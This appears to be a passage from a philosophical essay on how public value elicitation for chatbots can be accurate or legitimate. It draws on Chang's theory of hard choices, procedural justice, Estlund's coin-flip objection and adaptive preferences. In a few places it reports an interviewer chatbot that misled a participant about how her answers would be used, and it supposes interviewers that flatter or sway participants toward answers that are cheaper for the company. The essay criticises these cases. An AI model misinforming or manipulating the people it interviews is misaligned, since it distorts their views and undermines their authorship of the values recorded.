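Personal relationships make the idea more familiar. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang asks whether you have a reason to give Harry the $50 he needs for a Broadway ticket. You probably don't if he is a stranger, but you may if he is your friend or your lover. Chang thinks that when such a relationship is committed, the commitment gives you reasons you would otherwise lack. A promise also gives you a reason, but only because of a general principle that people should keep their promises, whereas Chang says that a commitment is itself the source of the reason. A commitment needs no response from anyone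 else, and you can withdraw it the next moment if you can no longer stand behind it.

### Two values for a chatbot's answer

The same argument applies to the chatbot's reply to the girl who is considering an abortion. Under one possible value, Companion, the chatbot puts her in touch with someone who has faced the same decision. Under another, Reflection, it helps her work out what she herself thinks. A participant cannot say that either would serve the girl better. Companion would be better if the chatbot could also tell her when the other person is free to talk, but the participant still cannot say that this improved version would serve her better than Reflection, so by Chang's argument the two values are on a par.

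The interviewer now asks the participant to choose, and she picks Companion. She may have committed to it long ago. Perhaps she was pregnant at nineteen, an older cousin helped her, and she has made a point of doing the same for others ever since. If so, she is reporting that commitment, and the record can match a value she held before the interview.

She may instead commit during the interview. Until then she saw the appeal of both values but had committed to neither. She had no earlier preference for Companion that the record could match, but she has authored the value if the interview left her free to decide for herself.

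She may also drift into choosing "companion" because it came first on the screen, because the interviewer sounded warmer about it, or because she wanted to finish. In that case, she had no earlier preference for the record to match, and she did not make one by choosing. Her values card could look the same whether she had an earlier preference, made one by choosing, or drifted.

An accurate record was possible even if she had no earlier commitment. It would show that she thought well of both values and put neither first. To meet the accuracy standard, organisers should therefore leave hard choices open. That is the right result if she drifted. But if she committed, they would discard the one thing she decided in the interview because she had not decided it earlier.

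### How an interviewer could tell

Someone who picks Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by deliberating. The choice alone does not show which, because the data would be the same in each case. Wang makes this point about training AI systems on preference data.

An interviewer can ask a follow-up question based on the small-improvement argument. After the participant picks Companion, the interviewer could describe a slightly better version of Reflection, check that she considers it better than the original, and ask her to choose again.

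| What happened when she picked Companion | Her likely response to the improved Reflection | Evidence from before the interview |
|---|---|---|
| She found the two equally good | She switches | No steady leaning |
| She drifted between options on a par | She may stay or switch, and has little to say for either | No steady leaning |
| She committed during the interview | She stays, and can say what she stands for | No steady leaning |
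| She had already committed to it or preferred it | She stays, unless her preference was slight | Her past advice or choices fit Companion |

Participants would not need to know any philosophy to take this test. That is an advantage, since Wang doubts that surveys could offer "incommensurable" as an answer because few people can distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty.

The test is worse at distinguishing drift from commitment. Someone who drifted may stay with Companion to seem consistent, and since choosing something tends to make people like it more, she may soon sound committed. The interviewer could also ask about related cases. If she is committed to Companion, she will probably want something similar for a boy whose girlfriend is pregnant, and she will mind if the organisers drop Companion. A second interview weeks later is weaker evidence than it seems, because if her answer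 has changed, she may have drifted the first time, or she may have made a real commitment and since withdrawn it.

Interviewers can at least let participants answer that both values would be good and that they don't want to put either first, so fewer of them will have to drift.

### Putting a value into words

Some values partly exist before the interview and are partly formed during it. Klingefjord and colleagues started from Charles Taylor's view of values. In his essays on human agency, Taylor argues that people often have only a confused sense of what matters to them, and that articulating it partly shapes it. He also holds that an articulation is an attempt to be faithful to something, and that it can be shallow, distorted or self-deceiving.

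A participant who feels annoyed at the thought of anyone lecturing the girl could express this as "people should mind their own business" or as "advice should come from someone who has been there". Her choice of wording would affect what she does next. If she settled on the first, she might keep her distance from a friend in trouble, whereas the second might lead her to look for someone who could help. Neither wording reproduces a thought she already had. But if she has always rushed to help her friends, the first is still inaccurate. Accuracy can therefore rule out some wordings even when it cannot identify a single correct one.

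Taylor also thinks that choosing has limits. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to decide between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and held that no values existed before the choice to guide him. Taylor objects that the student would then have had no dilemma, since he could have escaped it by deciding that one of the claims on him didn't count. His mother and his country must already have mattered. Chang's theory is similar in that people can create reasons only within limits set by their given reasons. So even when a participant commits during the interview, the record can still be checked against the concerns that made the choice hard for her.

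### If hard choices are ignorance or vagueness

Philosophers who reject parity explain hard choices in other ways, which leave more room for accuracy as a standard. Epistemicists hold that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that we merely don't know which. Wang describes this as a minority view. One objection to epistemicism is that if someone's doubts are evenly balanced, a small improvement to one option should decide her choice, because that option is now slightly more likely to be the better one. In hard choices, people often don't feel that a small improvement settles the matter.

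Even if epistemicism is true, it helps the accuracy standard only in some cases. If the participant doesn't know her own values well enough, a better interview could reveal the answer. But she may instead be unsure which reply would serve the girl better, and that fact is not among her values. An accurate record would then include her doubt, and the missing fact would be a matter of correctness.

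John Broome explains hard choices by vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe his example, which compares churches with Stonehenge. If we line up churches from least to most impressive, the first are clearly less impressive than Stonehenge and the last clearly more. Between them is a zone where it is indeterminate which is more impressive. Slightly improving a church in the middle of this zone will usually leave it in the zone, so vagueness can explain why small improvements don't settle the comparison, without adding a fourth relation to better, worse and equally good.

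We could line up versions of Companion in the same way, from giving the girl a stranger's phone number to arranging a long talk with an aunt she trusts. A participant might clearly rank Reflection above the first version and below the last, but have no clear ranking for some versions in between. An accurate record would show roughly where that range begins and ends, and organisers could test it by asking about versions near the edges. A record that simply put Companion first would be more precise than the participant's values.

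Accuracy therefore remains largely defensible as a standard if hard choices are vague. But a developer still cannot use it to decide what to do inside the zone of vagueness, where a person's earlier values do not exclude either answer. If the person now makes a decision there, she sets a boundary that her values had left vague. In Chang's theory, she may also have given herself a new reason.

### Whether willing can create reasons

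On Chang's theory, people can't justify just any choice by putting themselves behind it, because commitments decide the matter only when the given reasons are on a par. A participant who wants the chatbot to frighten the girl cannot make that right by committing to it, because the given reasons against it are stronger. Chang contrasts her theory with Kantian views on which the will is the only source of reasons. She thinks those views give people too much freedom, including the freedom to create reasons to maim and murder by willing them.

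This limits what a commitment can justify but does not explain how a commitment creates a reason. Chang's argument has three steps. First, to commit is to will something to be a reason, which is different from believing, desiring or planning. Second, anyone who does this presupposes that it can succeed, just as someone who stipulates a word's meaning presupposes that stipulating can give the word that meaning. Third, no principle independent of the will could plausibly supply the reason when someone commits.

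The second step does little to support her argument. People who perform a rain dance presuppose that dancing can bring rain, but it can't. Stipulation works because the meaning of a word depends on how people decide to use it, and critics deny that reasons depend on decisions in that way. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that the power to create reasons seems mysterious. She argues that social practices, principles, interests or values do not adequately explain it.

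The case for legitimacy does not depend on explaining how willing could create a reason. Even if it never does, a participant's earlier values may have left the choice between Companion and Reflection open, and she may have settled it herself. Other people could then have good grounds for treating the result as hers, just as we respect a friend's choice of career without explaining how it gave her reasons.

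The moral graph does not depend on Chang's later claims about the will either. Klingefjord and colleagues draw on her 2004 work on comprehensive values, from which they take the idea that people can sometimes resolve a conflict between two values by finding a broader one that includes both and shows how they fit together. This is closer to discovering a value than to making one, since a parent who moves from discipline to curiosity is supposed to learn what discipline was for. People would need to settle a conflict by an act of will only where no broader value reconciles the two, which may be true of some pairs of values with no edge between them in the graph.

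### Whose commitment counts

Chang's examples mostly concern a person's own life, such as a career, a partner or a haircut, but a chatbot's reply affects somebody else. A participant who commits to Companion may gain a reason to offer company to her friends, but it is much less clear why her commitment should change the answer given to a girl she has never met. The girl can make commitments too, and if she has committed to making up her own mind, that seems more relevant than the participant's commitment to how the chatbot should treat her.

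Laitinen and Sahlgren raise a similar problem about robots. They argue that a robot has no will of its own, so any commitment must come from people, and they doubt that the obvious candidates are in a position to make it. Designers can program a robot to prefer one option, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide, just as nobody can decide for a meeting in advance. Users can choose settings beforehand, but these may not cover the hard choices that come up later. People affected by the robot should perhaps also have a say. Whether a group can commit on behalf of its members depends on what gives the group its authority.

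They also point out that a stored commitment can create new hard choices. Suppose a model always puts Companion above Reflection because participants committed to that ranking. It then talks to a girl who is unusually good at thinking things through alone, so Reflection would work better than usual. The participants did not consider her case, and the model cannot ask them about it.

### Returning hard choices to people

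In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing AI systems that recognise hard choices. Wang quotes her as saying that a machine facing one "should halt its processing and await human input".

She does not think predicting the person's answer is enough. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she said in a 2025 talk that machines can predict how people would commit, but that the machines' values and ours will diverge unless people actually commit. This goes further than the objection that people haven't authorised predictions of their answers. A digital twin might correctly predict that a woman would commit to Companion, but until she did, she would have no more reason to choose Companion than Reflection, so the prediction would not match any value she held.

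In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview, Chang argues that a machine can do harm by picking between options even when neither is worse. She compares this to well-meaning parents choosing their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be a good one, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. The comparison is persuasive for decisions that shape a life, such as the girl's decision about her pregnancy, but less so for a chatbot's choice between two equally kind ways of opening a reply.

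*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and a team that includes roboticists and a logician are developing the idea with toy models. UKRI, the British public research funder, pays for it through a programme on AI safety. One application is recruitment, where the system would flag a hard choice between candidates and the hiring committee would then say which values matter most. The committee's answer would also affect how the algorithm works in future. The team will have to deal with the problem of stored commitments in this case, since the committee may feel differently about the next two candidates.

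The team is also working on an app for personal decisions. It would identify whether a user faces a hard choice, take her through the values involved and elicit commitments that could resolve it. This is very close to a values interview and carries the same risk that a user who accepts a well-worded commitment may have drifted into it.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had already used Chang's theory to argue for a stricter limit. Machine learning systems optimise an objective that reduces everything good or bad about a result to one number, and one number cannot represent parity. He also criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn what people value by observing their choices. If a person's preferences may be undetermined until she chooses, her past choices cannot always reveal them.

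Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring software. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of it. One requires equal error rates for men and women, and another requires equal selection rates. Several of the conditions behind these definitions generally cannot be met together. Goodman concludes that certain conceptions of fairness are on a par, that only people can commit to one, and that delegating the choice to AI would be impossible and unconscionable. But two definitions can be incompatible even though one is clearly better for the job, so he needs a further argument that these are on a par. His point about drifting is more convincing. If an organisation adopts whatever definition its software happens to use, nobody there has committed to it.

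Wang agrees that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices but thinks Chang's remedy is often impractical. A self-driving car might face many hard choices on a single journey, and handing each one to a passenger would be dangerous. Wang also asks why AI systems must recognise hard choices when people have long been content with ordinary software that can't. Wang answers partly that there may be no single correct set of weights for our values, in which case a system that needs exact weights will misrepresent those values. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, just as we would wonder about Sartre's student if he had found his decision easy.

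Wang suggests giving an agent several permissible sets of weights and treating a choice as hard when different sets make different options come out best. Wang has not tested the idea, but the example below uses invented scores to show how it would work. Each reply has a score from 0 to 10 for how well it serves each value, and its overall score is the weighted average of those scores.

| Reply | Companion | Reflection | Overall, if Companion counts for 40% | Overall, if Companion counts for 60% |
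|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find someone who has faced the decision | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| The same, slightly improved | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Help her think it through | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Lecture her | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both sets of weights rank the lecture last, so the agent can reject it without asking anyone. They differ on whether finding someone for her is better than helping her think, and the small improvement does not change that. The agent would therefore recognise a hard choice. This partly answers Goodman, because several numbers can represent a hard choice when one number cannot. Organisers would still have to find out which weights people consider permissible, and they could get the range wrong, so accuracy would matter here too.

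Wang's objection about cars applies much less to a chatbot, because a chatbot can ask the girl whether she would rather talk to someone or think it through first, and she can answer in a few seconds. A value target would then need to specify which choices the model should leave to her.

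## Legitimacy: when people count as authors of the values recorded

People's earlier values leave some choices about a chatbot open, so someone has to make them. Under the legitimacy standard, the acceptability of those choices depends on who makes them and under what conditions.

Wills work in much the same way. When a woman leaves her house to her niece, a court upholds the will if she understood what she was signing, nobody put improper pressure on her, and the document reflects what she decided. The niece gets the house even if the woman only made up her mind in the lawyer's office, and even if everyone who knew her had expected her to choose the nephew.

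In its strongest form, the legitimacy standard is the same claim applied to values. A value belongs to a participant if she settled on it under fair conditions, whether she had held it for years or formed it during the interview. Organisers therefore don't have to find out which happened, and for a single participant they often can't. For the same reason, even an accurate simulation cannot replace her, just as her relatives' correct guess cannot replace a will.

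### Three kinds of procedure

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. For example, two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a well-run trial can convict an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard, and a fair procedure makes its result fair. In a fair lottery, for example, the right winner is whoever holds the ticket that is drawn.

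Under the accuracy standard, a participant holds a value and the interview may get it wrong. Suppose two fair interviews lead the same woman to different values, though she hasn't changed her mind in between. A defender of accuracy must conclude that at least one of the records is wrong, but a defender of legitimacy can accept both, at least where her values leave the question open. We accept the result of a fair lottery in the same way, even though a second draw would have produced another winner.

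The two models also differ on whether a shortcut can reach the right result. An unfair trial can reach the right verdict, because a guilty man is still guilty even if the police forged his confession. But a lottery has no winner if nobody holds the draw, and research can't reveal who would have won.

Most interviews record some views the participant already held and some they formed during the interview. A participant may have believed for years that nobody should lecture the girl who is considering an abortion, but have no view on whether the chatbot should find her someone to talk to (Companion) or help her think (Reflection). A record that has the chatbot lecturing the girl is wrong, however fair the interview was. But because the participant had no earlier view on Companion or Reflection, putting Companion first can be right only because they chose it.

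### Being fair and seeming fair

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which concerns what people believe about those who govern them, from normative legitimacy, which sets a standard that power must meet. Organisers can raise perceived legitimacy, which is descriptive, without giving participants more power. Abiri cites a study in which legality alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people in China see policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment, such as respect from officials and a chance to speak, had a larger effect.

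A company could easily provide both, by publishing a numbered rulebook and having a courteous chatbot listen to people for fifteen minutes, and still ignore what they said. Abiri calls this kind of practice legitimacy-washing. High satisfaction in a survey, such as the moral graph trial's, can't rule it out.

The encyclopedia also quotes the political theorist David Beetham, whose view suggests a better test. He thinks power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe it is legitimate. Organisers could apply this by telling participants exactly what happened to their answers and asking whether the process met their own standards of fairness. Informed approval wouldn't prove that the process was legitimate, since people who expect little may accept too little, but it is much better evidence than uninformed approval.

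### The conditions of fair authorship

*False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) argues that consent matters because it lets people author their own lives, and it distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has nonalienation if the matter is settled in line with her own values and deep commitments. A company that correctly guesses a woman's values and acts on them without asking her may avoid alienating her from those values, but it denies her sovereignty. A woman who approves a badly written card describing her values just to end the interview has the last word, but the card may have little to do with what she cares about.

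For one person, accuracy mainly protects nonalienation, and legitimacy mainly protects sovereignty. But having the last word is worth little if somebody has deceived her or fixed the options. We can find the conditions of fair authorship by asking what could prevent a participant from really settling the question herself.

A participant has to know what her answer will be used for, or she may be answering a different question. "How should a chatbot talk to me?" and "How should it talk to everyone?" can have different answers. They did for a Christian participant in the moral graph trial, whom the chatbot misled on this point. A participant should know whose conversations the target will affect, who can overrule it and roughly how her votes count, since any of these could reasonably change what she says, but she doesn't need to understand PageRank.

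She also needs real alternatives. Enoch points out that a man who hands his wallet to a robber, even enthusiastically, does not give the robber a right to it. A survey worker who will be paid only if she approves a card is under a milder form of the same pressure. A more likely problem is that all the options are poor. Suppose both cards have the chatbot raise the subject of the girl's parents, and the participant picks the gentler card even though she thinks the chatbot shouldn't raise the subject. Enoch notes that when people choose the best of several bad options, their preference between those options can still be entirely their own. So the organisers may record that she prefers the gentler card to the harsher one, but not that she endorses it.

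Nobody may manipulate her, though any interviewer will influence her. If the interviewer says that some girls cannot safely meet a stranger and asks whether this changes her view of Companion, it gives her a reason she can assess. If it praises her thoughtfulness whenever she favours short replies, which are cheaper for the company, it gives her no reason to prefer them. One test is whether the influence would survive her finding out about it. The safety reason would, but the praise probably wouldn't. This test is not enough, because warnings did little to protect people in the experiments with biased writing assistants. Organisers also have to check the interviewer's methods, as well as whether participants stand by their answers.

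The participant must be able to reject the wording. Suppose she says that the chatbot may mention faith if the girl brings it up, but the card says that it should "be open to discussing faith". A model trained on that card could start the subject itself, even though an organiser may think the wording is a harmless abbreviation. She needs to see the final text and have a veto over what the organisers attribute to her, though not over the whole target.

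People should have an equal chance to take part. A project that holds its sessions on weekday afternoons, in one language, will leave out many people even if it treats everyone in the room equally. Organisers can give people an equal chance without having everyone attend. If they drew 500 American adults by lot, each adult would have the same chance, roughly one in half a million. A harder problem is deciding who belongs in the draw. If the girl in the question is sixteen, even a perfect lottery among adults excludes her, although she has more at stake than anyone eligible.

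Finally, she needs a way to revise what she said. A participant may say at twenty-two that the chatbot should always encourage girls to tell their parents, and learn at twenty-five that her best friend was beaten for doing so. If the company still presents the old answer as hers, it uses her earlier authority against her present judgement. People can change a will while they are competent to make one. A shared target cannot change every time one person changes her mind, but organisers could withdraw her card and reopen the whole target at set intervals. Abiri proposes scheduled amendments and a way to petition for changes, and would require the institution to respond.

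The damage from a failure depends on which condition is broken. If an interviewer deceives one woman, her card isn't her own work, but the other participants' cards may still be theirs. If organisers exclude a whole group, the target doesn't represent the public, even if every remaining card is genuine.

### Limits on changing people

Kanwal and Tran approach a similar problem by focusing on the AI system. They treat a person's preferences as part of what the system affects, along with her beliefs and the outside world, and propose limits, called meta-preferences, on how it may change them while trying to improve her life.

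| Criterion | What it requires of the system | Nearest condition of fair authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Not to cause too much conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values | None |
| Reflective endorsement | To keep her dissatisfaction with what happened low, as judged by the preferences she ends up with | Rejecting the wording; revising later |
| Bounded influence | Not to move her preferences too far from where they would have gone under a baseline | No manipulation |
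| Epistemic integrity | Not to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences | Knowing what the answer is for |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | To keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants | Real alternatives; revising later |

The match is loose. The chatbot that misinformed the Christian participant would fail the test of epistemic integrity, because it added an error. But epistemic integrity requires only that errors not grow, so an interviewer that said nothing about the purpose, and left her as ignorant as before, could pass. Inner coherence has no counterpart because people can author conflicting values. A participant may want the girl to be free to choose and also hope that she keeps the baby, and it is not the interviewer's job to resolve the conflict.

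Bounded influence is the most precise of the five. If π is the way the system behaves, π₀ is the baseline and θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, the influence at that time is the distance d between her expected preferences in the two cases:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The total of Δ(t) over the whole period may not exceed a budget B, and Δ(t) must stay below a maximum at every moment. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance measure, the budget, the maximum or the baseline.

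This is far from a rule against manipulation, as an invented example shows. Suppose we measure support for Companion from 0 to 10 once a day for 30 days, with a budget of 50 and a maximum of 5. A good argument raises one participant's support by 2 points for the whole period, which uses 2 × 30 = 60 points, so it fails. A trick raises another's by 4 points but wears off after three days, which uses only 4 × 3 = 12, so it passes. The argument would pass if the baseline were an interviewer who would have made the same argument, and Kanwal and Tran allow for this, suggesting a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. But then the result depends mostly on the choice of baseline, and somebody has to decide which influences are fair before measuring anything.

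A system could also satisfy all five criteria and leave people with no say. It might infer a woman's values from her messages without changing those values, add no errors to her beliefs, keep her options open and please her with the result, even though she had authored nothing. The proposal is about AI systems that people use over long periods, not about collecting principles from the public, so this is not really a fault in it. It adds attention to time to the conditions of authorship. A participant's satisfaction at the end of an interview matters less than whether she is still glad of it a year later.

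### From one's own values to rules for others

A participant who meets every condition of fair authorship has settled what she values, but this doesn't give her the authority to decide how a chatbot may treat other people. In the same way, a woman making a will can leave her niece her own house but not her neighbour's. Political philosophers have looked for the further authority mainly in consent, public justification and participation.

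Consent would have to come from the people whom the chatbot affects. One might say that the girl consents by using it, much as John Locke thought people could consent tacitly to a government. Later philosophers often take tacit consent to include simply living under a government. The argument is better for chatbots, because it is easier to stop using one than to leave a country. But it fails if her school provides only one chatbot, or if she doesn't know that a panel of strangers decided how it would answer her.

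In a theory of public justification, the test of a rule is whether all reasonable people could accept it. In one version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls convergence, they can accept it for different reasons. A Christian and an atheist might both agree that the chatbot should first ask the girl what kind of help she wants, the Christian because he trusts her conscience and the atheist because it is the girl's decision. This approach can protect people who did not take part. But organisers have to guess what those people could accept, and decide who counts as reasonable. The philosopher John Simmons objects more generally that showing a rule is justified is different from having the authority to impose it, which in his view requires actual consent.

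Participation seems the most natural source of authority for elicitation, but the losing side still needs a reason to go along with the result. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a properly conducted vote reveals the general will, so the losers learn that they were mistaken about it. Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, thinks this demands too much, because reasonable citizens may refuse to surrender their moral judgement on important matters to a majority or an expert. A participant who wanted Reflection can accept that Companion won without concluding that she was wrong.

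Participation is also limited by numbers, since 500 participants are only a small part of the public. Abiri accepts that small representative panels can help author rules for AI if the public can review their materials and proceedings, and if the institution adopting the rules must respond by either accepting the panel's proposals or justifying any departure from them. He also says that arrangements like Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, may legitimate how a company uses its power but not the fact that it has that power. The same limit applies to a company that convenes a perfectly fair panel, because it cannot give the panel authority that it lacks itself.

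A company can fairly say that it isn't governing anyone through much of what its chatbot does. A newspaper decides what its advice column says without a public vote, and most theories of legitimacy concern states, which can send people to prison. This defense is less convincing when millions of people rely on the same few systems to find out what the law allows. Abiri would reserve public authorship for systems that significantly affect speech, access, opportunity, or legal and administrative outcomes, and use lighter rules elsewhere. It would be sensible to draw the same distinction within a single target, so that a company could choose how warmly its chatbot greets the girl but would need a better claim to authority to decide whether she learns her legal options.

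Organisers also need less authority if they leave more choices to the girl, because a rule that the chatbot should ask her takes away much less of her control than a rule that fixes the answer for her.

### The coin-flip objection

Legitimacy must require more than a fair procedure. A coin flip is much easier to hold than a vote, and Estlund points out that it is as fair as anything can be between people who want different things. Yet we would not think that a coin flip gives citizens a strong moral reason to obey a law, so we must want more than fairness from a vote.

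Letting people talk first does not remove the problem. Estlund imagines a "Post-Deliberative Coin Flip", in which people exchange arguments and then choose at random among all the options that still have some support. Suppose that after four weekends of discussion, 90 people prefer Companion and 10 prefer Reflection. The coin flip gives each option a 50% chance. Drawing one person's name and letting her decide would be a different procedure, because it would give Companion a 90% chance. In the coin flip, an option's chance does not depend on how many people support it, as long as someone does, so in one way it is fairer than a vote. If we still prefer the vote, Estlund argues, it is probably because we think discussion and voting lead to better decisions.

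He considers the reply that discussion is valuable simply because it responds to good reasons. But if some reasons really are better, they are better by a standard that doesn't depend on the discussion, so anyone who gives this reply concedes his point.

He holds that a decision can be wrong and still be legitimate. Even good procedures produce some bad laws, and if legitimacy required correctness, nearly half the voters might deny the legitimacy of every close decision. His view, epistemic proceduralism, is that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that is better than chance at finding the right answer, and if reasonable citizens can accept the claim that no other fair procedure would do better.

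A defender of authorship can first reply, with good reason, that the standard requires people to author the result through a fair process, and that nobody authors the result of a coin flip. If the hundred people agreed to flip a coin, they would have authored the decision to flip it, but not the choice of Reflection. A vote at least makes the result depend on what they concluded.

Estlund could ask why this dependence matters unless people's conclusions are likely to be good. But we often care about it even when there is no correct answer. If nine of ten friends want Thai food, they would object to flipping a coin between Thai and Italian, even though they don't think Thai is the correct answer. So his argument shows that fairness is not enough, but it doesn't show that a fair procedure must always also tend to find the truth. Sometimes it only needs to count the wishes of the people who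 have to live with the result.

Advice about abortion differs from a choice of dinner because some answers could frighten the girl or put her in danger. A process no better than chance at avoiding those answers would be a bad way to choose, however faithfully it counted votes. Pure procedure is therefore a good model only for choosing among the answers that remain once participants have ruled out the clearly worse ones. Ruling those out is more like a trial, and organisers need some reason to think that the process usually gets it right.

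### Values formed under deprivation

An interview can meet every condition on the day and still record a value that the person holds because of injustice in her life. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person forms it in response to what is possible for her. The standard example is a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he never wanted them. Enoch discusses a more serious example, a young woman in a very conservative society who starves herself so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need. She sincerely prefers this. *Justice After Identity* warns that the preferences used to align AI may be adapted to oppressive conditions.

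Imagine a participant who grew up in a town where unmarried pregnant girls had to leave. She says that the chatbot should tell the girl to marry the father and keep quiet. Enoch's analysis suggests three explanations, and organisers should respond to each differently:

- She may have a false belief, for example that the girl would still have to leave town. Better information could change her answer.
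- She may think that marriage is the best of the girl's bad options. Her underlying value is then the girl's safety, and there may be nothing adaptive about it.
- She may prefer marriage and silence even to a life in which the girl could stay, unmarried and with support. Then the town may have shaped what she values, as well as what she thinks is possible.

It can help if the interviewer then asks whether the advice would be the same for a girl who has a safe home, money and a family that accepts her. But Enoch warns that it will be very hard to know which description fits a real person, and that finding out may require a morally unacceptable inquiry. Asking only poor or religious women whether their values are really their own would be insulting, even if some of the interviewer's suspicions were right.

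Adaptation is also not always bad. A teenager who discovers that she will never be a great composer may come to prefer philosophy, and nobody has wronged her. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Enoch limits his claim to adaptive preferences caused by injustice. He argues that these are less autonomous and that this has moral implications, including for how strongly they count against interference.

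If organisers threw out the participant's answer, they would commit a second injustice by taking away her say after the town had already restricted her life. She keeps the final say over her own life, and the chatbot should respect that when it talks to her. But her having made peace with an injustice is a weak reason to impose the same terms on a girl who hasn't, which is another reason why authoring a value isn't enough to make it a rule.

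Accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a perfect record of her earlier values would contain the same advice. Bounded influence doesn't solve it either, because an interviewer that left her view unchanged would score perfectly against a baseline of no intervention. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this baseline is inadequate where existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction, and that somebody then has to decide which changes would be improvements.

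### When a fair process ratifies a bad norm

*Position* extends the worry from individuals to whole populations. It cites UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults worldwide, including majorities in some countries, believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A fair worldwide process might therefore reject physical punishment while an equally fair national one approves it. The paper also warns that if people negotiate norms while holding such values, the procedure may endorse those values.

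Its remedy is a floor that no process may override. An AI system should be competent and should pursue competence only in ways that are factually accurate, honest and lawful. Pluralism applies to everything above that floor. The paper rejects the objection that the floor is merely a Western preference, arguing that each part, unlike views about gender roles, has a benchmark other than popularity. Accuracy is judged against the facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

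The floor would probably exclude the imaginary town's rule that a chatbot should conceal legal options from unmarried women, because the paper counts strategic omissions as dishonest. It is less effective against the paper's own example, hitting children at home, which is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. Because the paper measures competence by the user's goal, a chatbot could tell a parent who wants immediate obedience that smacking sometimes produces it, describe the harms accurately and stay above the floor. Ruling this out would require saying that the child's interests limit what the parent may ask for. That is a moral principle about whom one may hurt, and none of the four benchmarks supplies it.

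A defender of legitimacy can accept part of the objection. Rawls thought that political institutions could be legitimate without being just, and most people who lose an election think something similar. If a fair process produces a bad target, its legitimacy can be a reason to keep it until the next revision, even though critics are right that it is bad.

Some bad rules also undermine the conditions that made the process legitimate. If a chatbot hides legal options from unmarried women, it hides facts they would need to challenge the rule, so they lose a real opportunity to revise it. Legitimacy can exclude such a rule without any theory of which values are good, but it cannot exclude every bad rule this way. Children don't take part in the process, so a rule that harms them may leave all the participants as free and well informed as before.

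Some limits must therefore come from outside the process, but someone still has to write them down. As Estlund argues about experts, knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to rule. The paper recommends that developers publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. The limits therefore also need a fair process, though it can set a much higher bar for changes.

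### The accuracy that legitimacy needs

If a lawyer writes "nephew" in a will where his client said "niece", the will does not express her decision, no matter how patiently he listened. The same is true of a value target. Once a participant has decided, even if only a minute ago, the record can match her decision or misstate it. If the record misstates her decision, she is not its author, even if it carries her name.

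A participant's approval does not correct a mistake in her card, as the Christian participant's card showed. People skim, trust a fluent summary, or assume that it must include something they have said several times. Organisers can tolerate small differences of wording, and a reasonable test is whether the participant would object if someone pointed out the change.

Even after a fair interview, later steps such as merging cards, counting indirect votes and training the model can introduce the same fault. A group's decision is the outcome of the rule its members agreed to use, so miscounting a vote is as serious as misquoting a card.

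Accuracy doesn't require legitimacy, as in the example of the imaginary company that modelled citizens without asking them. Legitimacy does require an accurate record of what people decided, but their decisions don't have to match what they thought before. Their earlier answers can still help the organisers check whether the interviewer swayed them. If a participant who wanted the girl to decide for herself ends the interview insisting that the girl's parents should decide, she may have heard a good argument. If she can't give one and the transcript doesn't contain one, the organisers should suspect that the interviewer swayed her.

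## How the choice of standard changes the design of a process

An organiser has to choose a standard before inviting anyone, because accuracy and legitimacy call for different invitations, questions and tests of success. Past organisers seldom made that choice explicitly, so it is better to judge their aims by what they measured.

### What past projects counted as success

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which 1,002 Americans wrote and voted on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues then trained one research model using the public's list of principles and an otherwise identical model using Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

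The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Most people would call less bias an improvement, so this result is evidence about correctness. It doesn't show that the list matches the public's values or that the public wrote it, since a good list written by three philosophers could have produced the same scores.

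Another test compared the models' answers with American opinion surveys. The public model matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the public's principles about impartiality. The model may therefore have resembled the public less because it followed the public's principles. Matching survey opinions is the wrong test for an accurate value target, since people can hold firm views and still want a chatbot not to take sides.

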